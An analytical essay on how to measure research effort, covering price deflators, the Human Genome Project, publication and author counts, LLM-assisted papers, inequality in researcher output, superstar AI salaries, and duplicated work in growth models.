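A research price index tracks the cost of what laboratories buy, including people's time. The best known is the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a US statistical agency, compiles for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. According to NIH's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index* page, the yearly change in this index indicates how much NIH's budget must change to keep its purchasing power. *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (Sekar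 and Angert, 2025) uses the index to estimate that NIH's 2025 budget could buy 8.8% less than its 2003 budget, although it was much larger in dollars.

NIH's *Biomedical Research and Development Price Index (BRDPI)* (2012) reports that the index grew by 2.9% in 2010 and 2.8% in 2011, which is between the long-run growth rates of consumer prices and graduate pay. The third row of the table is only a rough guess, because it applies the higher of these rates to all 20 years.

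The biomedical index is flawed for this purpose because it depends partly on NIH's own rules. NIH limits the salary a researcher can charge to a grant. It froze the limit in 2011, which slowed the index's growth that year, and it forecast even slower growth for 2012 because the limit was about to fall by $20,000. If universities make up the difference from their own funds, the research costs as much as before, but the index rises more slowly.

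Other research price indices can rise more slowly than consumer prices. The official US index for all research and development, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* data, rose from 100 in 2017 to 119.4 in 2024. Consumer prices rose by 28% over the same period, so dividing spending by the research index would show effort growing faster than dividing it by consumer prices would. Anyone estimating research effort needs to know how statisticians built an index before using it in place of a wage.

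The choice of deflator matters less over longer periods. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, used their own research price index and found that American research effort grew about 17-fold between 1935 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues found 23-fold growth between the 1930s and the 2000s, partly because their spending data included software, music, books and films. Alston and Pardey also objected that Bloom and colleagues' spending series measures a stock of capital, but it records gross investment, a yearly flow.

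The most useful check on this method is to compare its results with a direct count of people. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues compare their estimate of effective researchers for the whole United States with the number of full-time equivalent researchers, and the two series rise at a very similar rate from 1950. This is good evidence that the method can measure the growth of research in a whole country, but it doesn't show that the method gets the number of people right in a single field or project.

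### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA from 1990 to 2003, is a good project to test the conversion on because its cost and many of its participants are on record. The US National Human Genome Research Institute puts American spending at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Extending the graduate wage back from 1995 at 3.3% a year gives about $42,500 in 1991, which converts the budget to 63,500 researcher-years. Wages rose faster than prices during the project, so a better figure is about 60,000.

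The 2004 paper on the finished sequence has more than 2,800 authors. If they had all worked full time for the whole 13 years, they would have supplied about 36,000 researcher-years. If they averaged five years each, which seems more realistic, the total would be 14,000. The conversion therefore gives 1.6 to 4 times as many researcher-years as the author list. The true gap is wider, because the authors came from several countries and the budget covers only the American share.

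Some of the gap comes from spending on sequencing machines, chemicals, university overheads and technicians who were not authors. The budget also paid for work other than the human sequence, such as maps of the genome, the DNA of other species and research on ethics. The institute estimated that the first draft of the human sequence cost about $300 million worldwide. At the graduate wage for 2000, about $57,000, that is only 5,300 researcher-years. Here the boundary rule changes the answer by a factor of 11, far more than any choice of deflator would.

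The project also fits poorly in a reference class for problems of unknown difficulty. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and they were nearly right. A problem whose cost people can predict that accurately fails Cotton-Barratt's 30% test.

### Where the number of people and the number of effective researchers differ

For any budget, the two numbers are related as follows:

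effective researchers = actual researchers × (their average pay ÷ the wage used) ÷ (share of spending that goes on pay)

If researchers earn exactly the wage used to convert spending, and pay takes half the budget, there are two effective researchers for each real one. Equipment costs therefore inflate the number of effective researchers, but they distort its growth only if their share of the budget changes. If pay fell from 60% of a field's budget to 30%, the number of effective researchers would double even if the field hired no one. Alston and Pardey consider it perilous to assume that labour is the only input, or that it stays in proportion to spending, especially over very long periods. That criticism seems right for a single field, where one new instrument can change the whole budget.

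The errors can also cancel. According to *NIH Funding FY1994 FY2016*, about 83% of NIH's budget goes to outside research, which supports more than 300,000 scientists and technical staff. The budget was about $30 billion in 2015, so the outside share was about $25 billion, or 270,000 effective researchers at the graduate wage. That is close to the true number, but probably by luck. If 60% of the money went to pay, which is a guess, each person received about $50,000 on average, little more than half the graduate wage. Many of them were students or technicians, or worked on NIH projects only part-time. The low average pay per person offset the spending on things other than pay.

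Foreign wages cause a similar problem. Ricón questioned the use of American pay for companies in Taiwan and Europe. If researchers at the chip companies earned a third of the American wage in 1995 and half of it in 2015, the companies would have had more researchers than the conversion implies in both years, but the number would have grown 5.4-fold instead of 8.1-fold. When foreign pay is catching up with American pay, dividing spending by an American wage exaggerates the growth of effort.

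Converting spending into researchers misses most of the work that people do for little or no money. A doctoral student with a stipend of $30,000 in 2015 counts as a third of a researcher, and a volunteer counts as nothing. Pure mathematics often has no project budget to convert. An estimate based on grant money would miss most of the effort on the classification of finite simple groups, because universities paid the mathematicians for teaching and research together.

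Bloom and colleagues see an advantage in weighting researchers by pay, because if a field hires its best researchers first, the less able people who join later earn less and add less to the total. This works only where pay follows ability. Ricón doubted that it does in universities, where someone who is coasting may earn as much as a gifted colleague, and thought the assumption safer in the chip industry. But even in chips, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues suggested in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, the most talented people may have left for software. The NIH salary limit also compresses pay at the top, since under NIH notice NOT-OD-25-025 no grant can cover more than $221,900 a year of anyone's salary.

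In artificial intelligence, the conversion fails badly. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. If the graduate wage kept growing at 3.3% a year, it had reached about $129,000 by then. Dividing OpenAI's annualized spending by that wage gives 104,000 effective researchers, but the company had only a few thousand employees in total.

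AI companies spend much of their research budgets on computing, so dividing a budget by the average graduate's pay gives more researchers than the company employs. High salaries explain part of the rest of the gap, since an AI researcher who earns $1 million counts as nearly eight effective researchers. Competition between companies can raise salaries in a single year without adding any research time, while the deflator, which averages the pay of all graduates, hardly changes. For these companies, it is better to count research staff directly and record spending on computing separately.

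## Using publication counts as a measure of effort

Employers usually keep records by laboratory rather than by research topic, so a university can report how many biologists it employs but not how many years they spent on breast cancer. Researchers' papers, however, are public and dated, and databases sort them by subject. When nobody has recorded the people or money devoted to a topic, an estimator can count the papers about it instead. People have done this for topics from heart disease to AI alignment.

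Economists usually treat papers, like patents, as an output of research. To use them as an input, we need to know how much work a typical paper takes:

researcher-years = number of papers × researcher-years per paper

If 5,000 papers on a problem took half a researcher-year each, the effort was 2,500 researcher-years. Estimating only how fast effort grew doesn't require knowing the work per paper, as long as it stayed constant. The method also assumes that researchers' habits about what and where they publish are stable, and that the papers on the topic can be reliably identified.

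### Cancer and heart disease

In the published 2020 version of their study, Bloom and colleagues measured medical research effort by counting papers. They estimated the years of life gained as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell, and divided these by the number of papers on each disease in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They did this once with all the papers and once with only those labelled as clinical trials, which test treatments on people.

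Counting papers and counting trials gave very different results. Between 1975 and 2006, the years of life saved per cancer paper fell by 0.6% a year. At that rate, research productivity takes more than a century to halve. The years saved per cancer trial fell by more than 5% a year, which halves productivity within 14 years. For heart disease, between 1968 and 2011, the years saved fell by 3.7% a year per paper and 7.2% a year per trial.

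Both calculations use the same years of life saved, so the whole difference between their results comes from the counts. Cancer trials must have grown about five percentage points a year faster than cancer papers, which adds up to at least a fourfold difference by 2006. Cancer research appears nearly as productive in 2006 as in 1975 if we measure effort by papers, but it appears to have lost about four-fifths of its productivity if we use trials.

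A count of clinical trials probably tracks spending more closely than a count of all papers, because trials are expensive, but it leaves out the laboratory research that comes before them. A count of all papers includes that research but gives an editorial the same weight as a trial with thousands of patients, so neither count is clearly better.

### Whole and fractional counts

Most papers have several authors, and there are two common ways to credit them. Whole counting gives each author one full paper. Fractional counting divides the paper equally, so each of four authors gets a quarter. The fractional credits of everyone in a field add up to the number of papers, while the whole credits add up to the number of times an author's name appears on a paper, which is much larger. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) explains that, for the same reason, whole counts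 for individual countries add up to more than the world's total number of papers.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, show how the two are related:

fractional papers per author = whole papers per author ÷ average number of authors per paper

The Publication Plan's *New investigation reveals the number of authors named on research papers* (2016) reports on an analysis by The Economist of more than 34 million articles. It found that the average paper had 3.2 authors in 1996 and 4.4 in 2015. The average researcher's whole count rose from 2.1 papers a year to 2.3, but the fractional count fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

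Suppose that a field had 10,000 active researchers in 1996 and 20,000 in 2015, and that they published at these average rates:

| Measure | 1996 | 2015 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active researchers | 10,000 | 20,000 | 3.7% |
| Whole count | 21,000 | 46,000 | 4.2% |
| Fractional count (the number of papers) | 6,400 | 10,200 | 2.5% |

The whole count overstates the growth in researchers and the fractional count understates it. If the number of researchers had not changed, the whole count would still have risen by 10% and the fractional count would have fallen by 20%.

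Anyone who adds up the publication lists of a field's researchers, or the totals of its university departments, is using whole counts, perhaps without realizing it, and counts each joint paper several times. Plume and van Weijen found that the average number of authors per article rose from 3.5 in 2003 to 4.15 in 2013. Adding up publication lists over that decade would have made output appear to grow 1.7 percentage points a year faster than it did.

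### How much work goes into a paper

In the example, each paper took the equivalent of 1.6 active researchers for a year in 1996 and 2.0 in 2015. A longer record shows a larger change. *The use of animals in physiological science* reports that the physiology journal *Pflügers Archiv* published 42 research papers in 1950, with an average of 1.5 authors, and 63 in 2020, with an average of 7.3. The number of papers rose by half, while author credits rose sevenfold.

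Longer author lists could mean that each paper contains more work, or that authors have become more generous with credit. Both seem to be happening. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* found that successive cohorts of researchers trained at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published the same average number of articles, 3.6 each, although the number of authors per article more than doubled between 1995 and 2020. It also cites reports that a typical biology article now contains more data. But *Beyond genuine collaboration* argues that people sometimes add names for strategic reasons rather than for work done. In *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025), the average number of authors doubled from about four in 1991 to about eight in 2024, but the median rose only from three to five, so papers with very long author lists account for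 part of the increase in the average.

Astronomy has unusually good data on authors and publications. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (Knödlseder, 2026) counts authors, papers and pages in the field's main bibliographic database. Between 1975 and 2025, the number of authors grew by 4.3% a year, pages by 3.2% and papers by 2.0%. At those rates, the number of authors grew to more than eight times its 1975 level, while the number of papers less than tripled.

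Measuring effort by authors instead of papers can change a forecast by a factor of two. If effort grows at a steady rate g and the upper bound is 100 times the effort so far, the log-uniform model gives a chance of about g/ln(100) that the problem will be solved in the next year. For a problem that had received a fixed share of astronomers' attention, that chance would be 0.9% if we measured effort by authors and 0.4% if we measured it by papers.

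The number of authors is a better guide than the number of papers to the growth of effort in astronomy, though it is not a count of researcher-years. About 60,000 people published an astronomy paper in 2025, and 24% of them were publishing for the first time. Many of these newcomers were probably students, who may not stay in the field. But Knödlseder estimated that around 40% of active astronomers publish nothing in a given year, which would bring the community to roughly 100,000.

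Paper counts are least reliable when a field is getting harder. If later discoveries take more work, a typical paper probably takes more work too, and the count doesn't include the extra effort. For this reason, the estimated 0.6% yearly decline in cancer research productivity could understate the real decline.

### Whether researchers' habits are stable

Individual researchers' output has been steadier than their publication counts suggest. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, studied more than 40,000 researchers who published between 1900 and 2013. In recent decades, researchers published more papers early in their careers, but they also had more co-authors, and their output adjusted for co-authorship had not risen. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) reports a similar result for researchers who started between 1996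 and 2015. Their fractional output did not rise, and in the life sciences it fell slightly.

Computer science is the most favourable case for counting papers, because the number of papers is a good guide to the number of people publishing. Li and colleagues found that growth in the number of authors accounts for nearly all the growth in papers between 2010 and 2025, because fractional output per author hardly changed. For submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, growth in authors accounts for 101% of the growth in papers, so output per author fell very slightly.

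However, people can also change where they publish. Li and colleagues relied mainly on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Most of the new computer science authors there had already published elsewhere, so someone who used arXiv alone would mistake some established researchers' move to the site for new effort. The same trend appeared in an index of formally published papers, so this doesn't undermine the overall result, but it could seriously distort the count for a small topic whose researchers took up arXiv late.

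### Sorting papers by topic

Even for a narrow topic, there can be several reasonable ways to count papers. Lichtenberg (2018), who also used publications to measure cancer research, counted only papers that had a specific cancer as a main topic, whereas an earlier study had counted every paper that had it as a topic, main or not. An estimator can use either rule but has to apply the same one every year.

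Errors in applying a counting rule can be hard to spot. In *Counting Clinical Trials*, Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) tested the usual ways of finding trials in PubMed. Bloom and colleagues had counted papers that the National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, labels "Clinical Trial". The number with that label fell from 19,937 in 2005 to 7,518 in 2006, apparently because the library had switched to more specific labels such as "Randomized Controlled Trial". Counting by the original label alone would suggest that trials fell by 62% in one year.

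Automatic classifiers make a different kind of error. One from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, finds 99% of trials but also returns 92 other papers for every 8 trials. This is useful to someone who wants to find every trial and can discard the other papers by hand, but the number of papers returned would be a poor measure of a trend. If the number of trials stayed constant and the number of other papers returned doubled, the count would rise by 92%.

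Durvasula and colleagues trained language models to identify trials more accurately, using labels from GPT-4, and checked the results against papers they had sorted by hand. Their preferred model wrongly included 18 other papers for every 82 real trials, so if the number of wrongly included papers doubled, the count would rise by only 18%. They found 10,903 trials in 2010, and the number barely changed over the following decade, while the number of papers that cited trials nearly doubled. Review articles, which summarise existing research, made up much of that growth. The number of review-labelled papers that cited trials rose by 59% between 2013 and 2019.

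They concluded that the rise in trials reported by Bloom and colleagues resulted from poor classification. That goes further than their evidence allows. Their data start in 2010, four years after the cancer series ended and only a year before the heart disease series did, so they tested the method on a different period. They had a good reason to start then, because medical journals had only recently settled on a standard format for reporting trials. The number of trials may really have grown quickly between 1975 and 2006. Still, until someone sorts the earlier papers with similar care, the dramatic results based on trial counts deserve less confidence than their precise growth rates suggest.

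### Papers that follow success

Breakthroughs also lead to more papers, as funders offer money, newcomers join the field, and researchers write reviews, commentaries and follow-up studies. Durvasula and colleagues read a random sample of 200 papers that cited trials and found that 37% were reviews. These reviews came after the trials they cited, so they can't have contributed to those trials.

Counting papers published after a problem was solved makes the problem look harder than it was. Suppose researchers published 100 papers a year on a problem for 20 years, solved it, and then published 1,000 a year for the next three years. The solution came after 2,000 papers, but a count made three years later would include 5,000. If that figure went into a reference class, an open problem with 2,000 papers would seem to have received less than half the effort needed for a solution.

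Stopping the count when specialists accept the solution removes most of this error, although some papers on earlier work may not have been published yet. It doesn't remove a surge in papers that began before the solution, when an approach started to look promising and attracted funding. Cancer and heart disease have no stopping date, because treatments improve every year and some of each year's papers follow from earlier improvements.

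The evidence that publication counts track funding is weaker than one might expect. In astronomy, the rapid postwar growth in authors, papers and pages slowed sharply between 1970 and 1975. In 1982, Theodor Schmidt-Kaler attributed this to financial difficulties around the world and possibly to limits on the supply of talented people. Knödlseder points out that the field has kept growing exponentially since, which is evidence against any fixed limit. The slowdown may also be partly an artefact of the data. Two older sets of author counts show a less pronounced change, and the database's records of authors' institutions improved in 1975, possibly because its management changed.

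### Papers written with language models

Language models can now do much of the drafting, which may weaken the link between the number of papers and the human work behind them. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) used changes in word frequency to estimate the share of text in 1.1 million papers that language models had modified. The share rose steadily up to September 2024, fastest in computer science, and was lower in mathematics and the Nature journals. It was higher in shorter papers and in those whose first authors posted preprints more often.

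*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that researchers who adopted LLMs produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. It also finds that complex writing, once a sign of a good paper, had become a sign of a weak one. This makes it harder to correct for the extra papers by giving less weight to the ones that look careless.

The size of the increase in researchers' output after they adopt LLMs is in dispute. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) gives estimates of 36.2% for arXiv, 52.9% for the biology site bioRxiv and 59.8% for the social science site SSRN, but argues that the method can't show that LLMs caused the increases. The original study dated each researcher's adoption from the first paper that a detector flagged. Researchers who write more papers have more chances of being flagged, so a rise in output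 could come first and make someone look like an adopter. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet published a comment on the study in May 2026, and *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defended the link two months later.

Li and colleagues' results are more useful for measuring effort across a whole field, because they don't depend on detecting who used a model. In computer science, where model use seems to be highest, most of the growth in arXiv papers between 2022 and 2025 still came from an increase in the number of authors. Authors who were already publishing wrote more, but newcomers wrote less, which kept the average number of papers per author nearly flat. This suggests that paper counts still tracked the number of authors in 2025. They may not have tracked hours of work, since an author who saves time on drafting can spend it on more research or on something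 else.

If language models do raise output, they distort the recent growth rate of a paper count much more than its total. Suppose a field's effort has grown at a steady 4% a year, and that over three years the models gradually raise the number of papers per researcher-year by 25%. Those three years contain only 11% of all the work, so a full count of papers would be less than 3% too high. But the number of papers would grow by more than 11% a year, and putting that rate into L/g would give a total of about 9 years of current work instead of the correct 25. An estimator who needs a growth rate should take it from the years before 2023, or from a count of people.

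## Unequal researchers and duplicated work

Counting researchers avoids most of the problems with counting papers, but it treats every researcher-year as equal effort. Some researchers achieve far more than others in the same time, and people working on the same problem in parallel often repeat each other's work. Estimators can adjust a headcount for both, but each adjustment requires a number that is hard to measure.

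### How unequal researchers' output is

In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician, counted how many publications each chemist had in the index *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916, and how many contributions each physicist had in a historical reference work. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, summarises the pattern he found, now known as Lotka's law:

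number of authors with n papers ≈ number of authors with one paper ÷ n²

Under Lotka's formula, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two and 11 have three. The formula implies that 61% of authors have only one paper, close to the 60% that Lotka observed. Black's *Lotka's law* gives a more general version, in which the exponent is often nearly 2 but doesn't have to be exactly 2.

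Lotka's lists left out everyone who published nothing. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, studied the whole staff of large laboratories and reported that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. In a typical case from his data, reproduced in Zener (1968), *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, and a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers.

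Shockley found that researchers' output was roughly lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. He suggested that this was because a paper requires several abilities, such as choosing a good problem and finishing the work, and output is proportional to their product. Modest differences in each ability can then produce large differences in output. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight tasks would produce 1.5⁸, or about 26 times, as much.

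The lognormal and Lotka's law give similar pictures of ordinary researchers but disagree about the most prolific. Under Lotka's law, average output keeps rising as the group grows, because larger groups include more extreme people. Lotka's own data don't support this. Zener (1970) showed that they fall rapidly away from the predicted line at high output. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) found that Lotka left out much of the high-output data when he fitted his law, and that he fitted a straight line to a logarithmic graph, a method statisticians now consider unreliable. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the chemists' data with a version of the law in which very high outputs are rarer than the inverse square implies. For the most productive people, a lognormal or a power law with a cutoff is probably safer.

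### Separating luck from ability

Some of the variation in success is luck, which an estimator would not want to count as effort. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and co-authors proposed a model in which the number of citations a paper receives is the product of two factors:

citations = Q × p

Here p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same lognormal distribution for everyone, and Q is a personal factor that stays constant throughout a scientist's career. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating Q:

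Q = exp(average of ln(citations) − μ)

where μ is the average of ln(p). Suppose exp(μ) is 10, and a scientist's three papers have 5, 20 and 80 citations. Their geometric mean is 20, so Q is 2. If the best paper had instead received 800 citations, the scientist's average would have risen from 35 to 275, almost eightfold, but Q would only have risen to 4.3. The logarithm stops one lucky paper from dominating the estimate.

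*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted a version of the model to creative careers, treating productivity, Q and luck as jointly lognormal, and got results consistent with those for scientists. However, *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) points out that the model explains differences between people much better than changes within one person's career. A fixed Q would give a scientist's best five years the same weight as their worst five.

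Q may not measure ability at all. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from a model in which each author cites a few papers at random and copies some of their references. The simplest version contradicts the evidence from careers, but an upgraded version could also explain that evidence. A scientist with many highly cited papers is therefore not necessarily more able.

### Counting researchers by weight

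A talent-weighted count multiplies each person's time by a talent weight, usually their output divided by the average:

weighted effort = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … 

where t is a person's time in researcher-years and w is their weight. Take 100 researchers who each work for one year and whose output follows Lotka's law:

| Papers per researcher | Researchers | Total papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
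| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 to 9 | 11 | 62 |
| 11 to 41 | 5 | 107 |
| 122 | 1 | 122 |
| All | 100 | 403 |

The group has 100 researchers, who average 4.03 papers each. If each researcher is weighted by their number of papers divided by that average, the weighted sum is also 100, because the weights average 1. If the unit is a researcher who writes one paper, the weighted sum is 403. For the group as a whole, weighting changes only the unit.

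Weighting matters a great deal when the group splits up. Suppose the ten most prolific researchers work on one problem and the other 90 on another. The second problem receives nine times as much effort by headcount, but after weighting, the first receives nearly twice as much (64 researcher-years against 36).

The effective number, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how concentrated the work is. It equals 100 when everybody produces the same amount and 1 when one person does everything. For this group it is about 9. (It is different from the number of effective researchers, which is spending divided by a wage.) An estimator can count 100 people fairly reliably, but the low effective number shows that the weighted total depends heavily on a few people's records. If the top researcher had written 61 papers instead of 122, the total would have fallen from 403 to 342 and the effective number would have risen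 to 16.

### Why the weights are hard to trust

Paper and citation counts reflect position as well as ability. The head of a laboratory may appear on papers written mostly by others, and well-known scientists find it easier to win grants and attract readers. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, Price modelled a process in which each success makes the next more likely, and found an inverse-square law as a limiting case. The output of equally able people could therefore be distributed much as Lotka found.

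Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, link each shape of distribution to a different process. For example, they link the lognormal to people's output growing at different proportional rates. Such work can narrow down how inequality arises, but a person's output could still grow faster because of ability, better equipment or a well-connected supervisor.

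Weighting researchers by a reputation they earned by solving the problem being measured is a worse mistake. Andrew Wiles's reputation owes a great deal to his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Counting only Wiles and Richard Taylor, the theorem took about nine researcher-years, eight of them Wiles's. If Wiles had a weight of 30 and Taylor a weight of 1, the total would be 241. Someone just as able who has worked on an open problem without success has no prize and might get a weight of 1. If the open problem had also received nine years of such work, it would seem to have received about 27 times less effort than the theorem.

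Anyone who weights researchers by ability should base the weights only on what each person had done before starting on the problem, and use the same rule for open and solved problems. This is rarely practical for more than a few famous cases. When the researchers on the open and solved problems had a similar mix of abilities, leaving the weights out is simpler, because they would raise both effort figures by the same factor.

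### What star pay shows

Weighting researchers by pay avoids some of this hindsight, because employers set pay before they know what a researcher will achieve. Artificial intelligence is the most extreme example. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to over $30 million for a star at a leading company. By this measure, one star would count as about 600 postdocs.

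Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues that the gap in quality could be far smaller. It draws on the economist Sherwin Rosen's account of superstar pay, in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in income when one person's work reaches a huge market and several less able people cannot replace the best one. Usain Bolt won the 2012 Olympic 100 metres by 0.12 seconds, but most people don't remember who came second. Both of Rosen's conditions plausibly hold in AI. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, so one improvement reaches all of them. AI companies also have too little computing power to run every experiment, so knowing which ones to try is valuable.

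Factors other than talent also raise the pay of the best-known researchers. They know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, many of them manage teams, and companies that believe they are in a race will pay heavily for a small advantage. Pay is therefore a poor measure of talent at the very top, where the weights matter most. Epoch AI also knows of no good way to measure researcher quality directly, since existing tests use small, isolated tasks and don't cover large projects that need a lot of coordination. The figure of 600 is better read as a very loose upper limit than as an estimate.

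### Whether growing fields recruit weaker researchers

As a profession grows, it may also have to recruit less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Their July 2026 appendix puts the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021.

They inferred ability from pay. If a growing profession takes in weaker people, pay within it should become more unequal, and the people who leave it should tend to earn less than those who stay. Both were true of American researchers. Most of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability came from the expansion of college education, which brought less able people into graduate jobs of all kinds. Researchers became a smaller share of graduates, which by itself raised their average ability slightly.

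The number of researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017. If their average ability fell by 49%, research effort weighted by ability rose only about threefold. Dividing research spending by average pay doesn't correct for this. Average pay reflects average ability, so the division only gives the number of researchers.

Other data give Ekerdt and Wu some support. Average test scores fell among scientists and engineers, but not among other workers, between two groups of Americans, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the inventors' results could reflect less experience rather than less ability. People may also now need to learn more before they can contribute.

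The estimate depends mainly on how much pay dispersion increased. Their appendix implies that if something else caused a tenth of the increase among both researchers and other graduates, the estimated fall in ability would shrink by about 15%. The superstar effect is an obvious candidate, since it can widen pay gaps without changing who becomes a researcher. The starting year also matters, because the estimated fall since 1970 is only 37.6%. Average ability probably fell, but the claim that it halved is much less certain.

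A national average also provides little information about one problem, because a topic that becomes famous may attract better researchers as it grows, drawing them away from other topics. Estimates for an individual problem should therefore not use the 49% figure without evidence about who started working on it.

### Whether the sum or the best person matters

In the threshold model, a problem is solved once everyone's combined effort, weighted or not, is large enough. Some problems may need one person who is good enough. Epoch AI illustrates this with a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all learn from the same two.

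If the best person matters most, a larger field helps mainly because it is more likely to include someone exceptional. How much it helps depends on the distribution of ability. Under Lotka's law, the best person in a field ten times as large is typically ten times as productive. Under a lognormal in which the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 people typically produces about 12 times as much as the median person, and the best of 1,000 about 24 times as much. Ten times as many people therefore only about doubles the best person's output. Because the two distributions give such different results, the dispute about the top end of Lotka's data matters a lot.

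Progress on most large engineering projects is closer to the sum of everyone's contributions. Apollo needed thousands of components that many competent engineers could design. Fermat's Last Theorem looks more like a problem where progress depends on the best person, although Wiles also relied on other people's results. For such problems, a thousand failed researcher-years by ordinary researchers are weaker evidence of difficulty than the threshold model implies, because the right person may not have tried yet.

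### Duplicated work

Even equally able researchers do not add up neatly if they work on the same thing at the same time. Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth allows for this with a duplication exponent, λ:

new ideas per year = A^φ × L^λ

A is the stock of existing ideas, L is the number of researchers, and φ measures how much existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas if λ is 1, but if λ is below 1 it produces less than twice as many, because some researchers make the same discoveries.

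| λ | Effect of a tenfold rise in staff | Rise in staff needed for ten times the effective effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.75 | 5.6-fold | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.8-fold | 10,000-fold |

With λ at 0.5, ten times as many researchers do only 3.2 times as much useful work.

Growth statistics do little to narrow the range for λ. In Jones's model, long-run growth in income per person is λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the labour force. If incomes grow at 2% a year and the labour force at 1%, λ/(1 − φ) must be 2, which fits a λ of 1 with a φ of 0.5 or a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.75. Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 model omits λ, which amounts to setting it at 1, but their 2026 appendix includes it. Anyone making an estimate without direct evidence of duplication should at least try λ values of both 0.5 and 1.

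In Ekerdt and Wu's model, average ability falls when researchers become a larger share of the workforce, whereas duplication increases with their number even if their share stays the same. An economy can therefore have both. The sixfold rise in American researchers becomes about threefold after adjusting for ability, and about 1.8-fold after also adjusting for duplication with λ at 0.5.

Epoch AI describes an alternative to the power law for modeling duplication. In this model, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, researchers pick ideas independently from a limited pool, so each additional researcher finds fewer ideas that nobody else has found. If ten researchers find half of the ideas in the pool, 100 will find 99.9% of them, so ten times as many researchers find only twice as many ideas. Duplication gets worse as the pool empties, which no single value of λ can reproduce.

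In the threshold model, λ changes both the effort to date and the yearly chance of a solution. Without this adjustment, a field growing by 10% a year, with an upper bound 100 times the effort so far, had a 2.1% chance of a solution each year. If λ is 0.5, useful effort grows only about half as fast, so the chance falls to about 1%, assuming the upper bound is again 100 times the adjusted effort.

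The adjustment also shrinks large, fast projects more than small, slow ones. On the high figures given earlier, Apollo took 380,000 researcher-years over eight years and the classification of finite simple groups took 2,700 over 27 years, a ratio of 141. If staff were spread evenly over each period and λ is 0.5, the adjusted efforts are about 1,700 and 270, a ratio of about 6.

That result assumes that everyone in a project worked on the same problem, which they didn't. If Apollo's researchers had divided into 1,000 equal teams, each building a different component, they would have duplicated work only within each team, and the adjusted total would be about 55,000, more than 200 times the classification's. An estimator therefore has to decide which researchers were working in parallel on the same problem before applying λ, and the records of most historical projects don't include that information.

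## Evidence that each step of progress takes more researchers

Even a headcount that allows for ability and duplication measures only the work people put in. Anyone who compares an old problem with a new one also needs to know whether the same amount of work used to buy more progress. Bloom and colleagues approached this by calculating research productivity:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective researchers

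If it takes 1,000 effective researchers to raise wheat yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 to get the same 2%, research productivity has halved.

### The American economy since the 1930s

For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the 2017 version of their study, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall came from the rise in effort, since growth slowed by a factor of less than two. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, and it recovered slightly in the 1990s, when growth picked up.

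Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant. The national figures seem to refute this, but defenders of the theories replied that a growing economy makes more kinds of product. If the number of researchers and the number of products both double, each product has as many researchers as before, and research on each one may be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single products, where this defence doesn't apply.

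### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is growth of 35% a year. That rate held steady through 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

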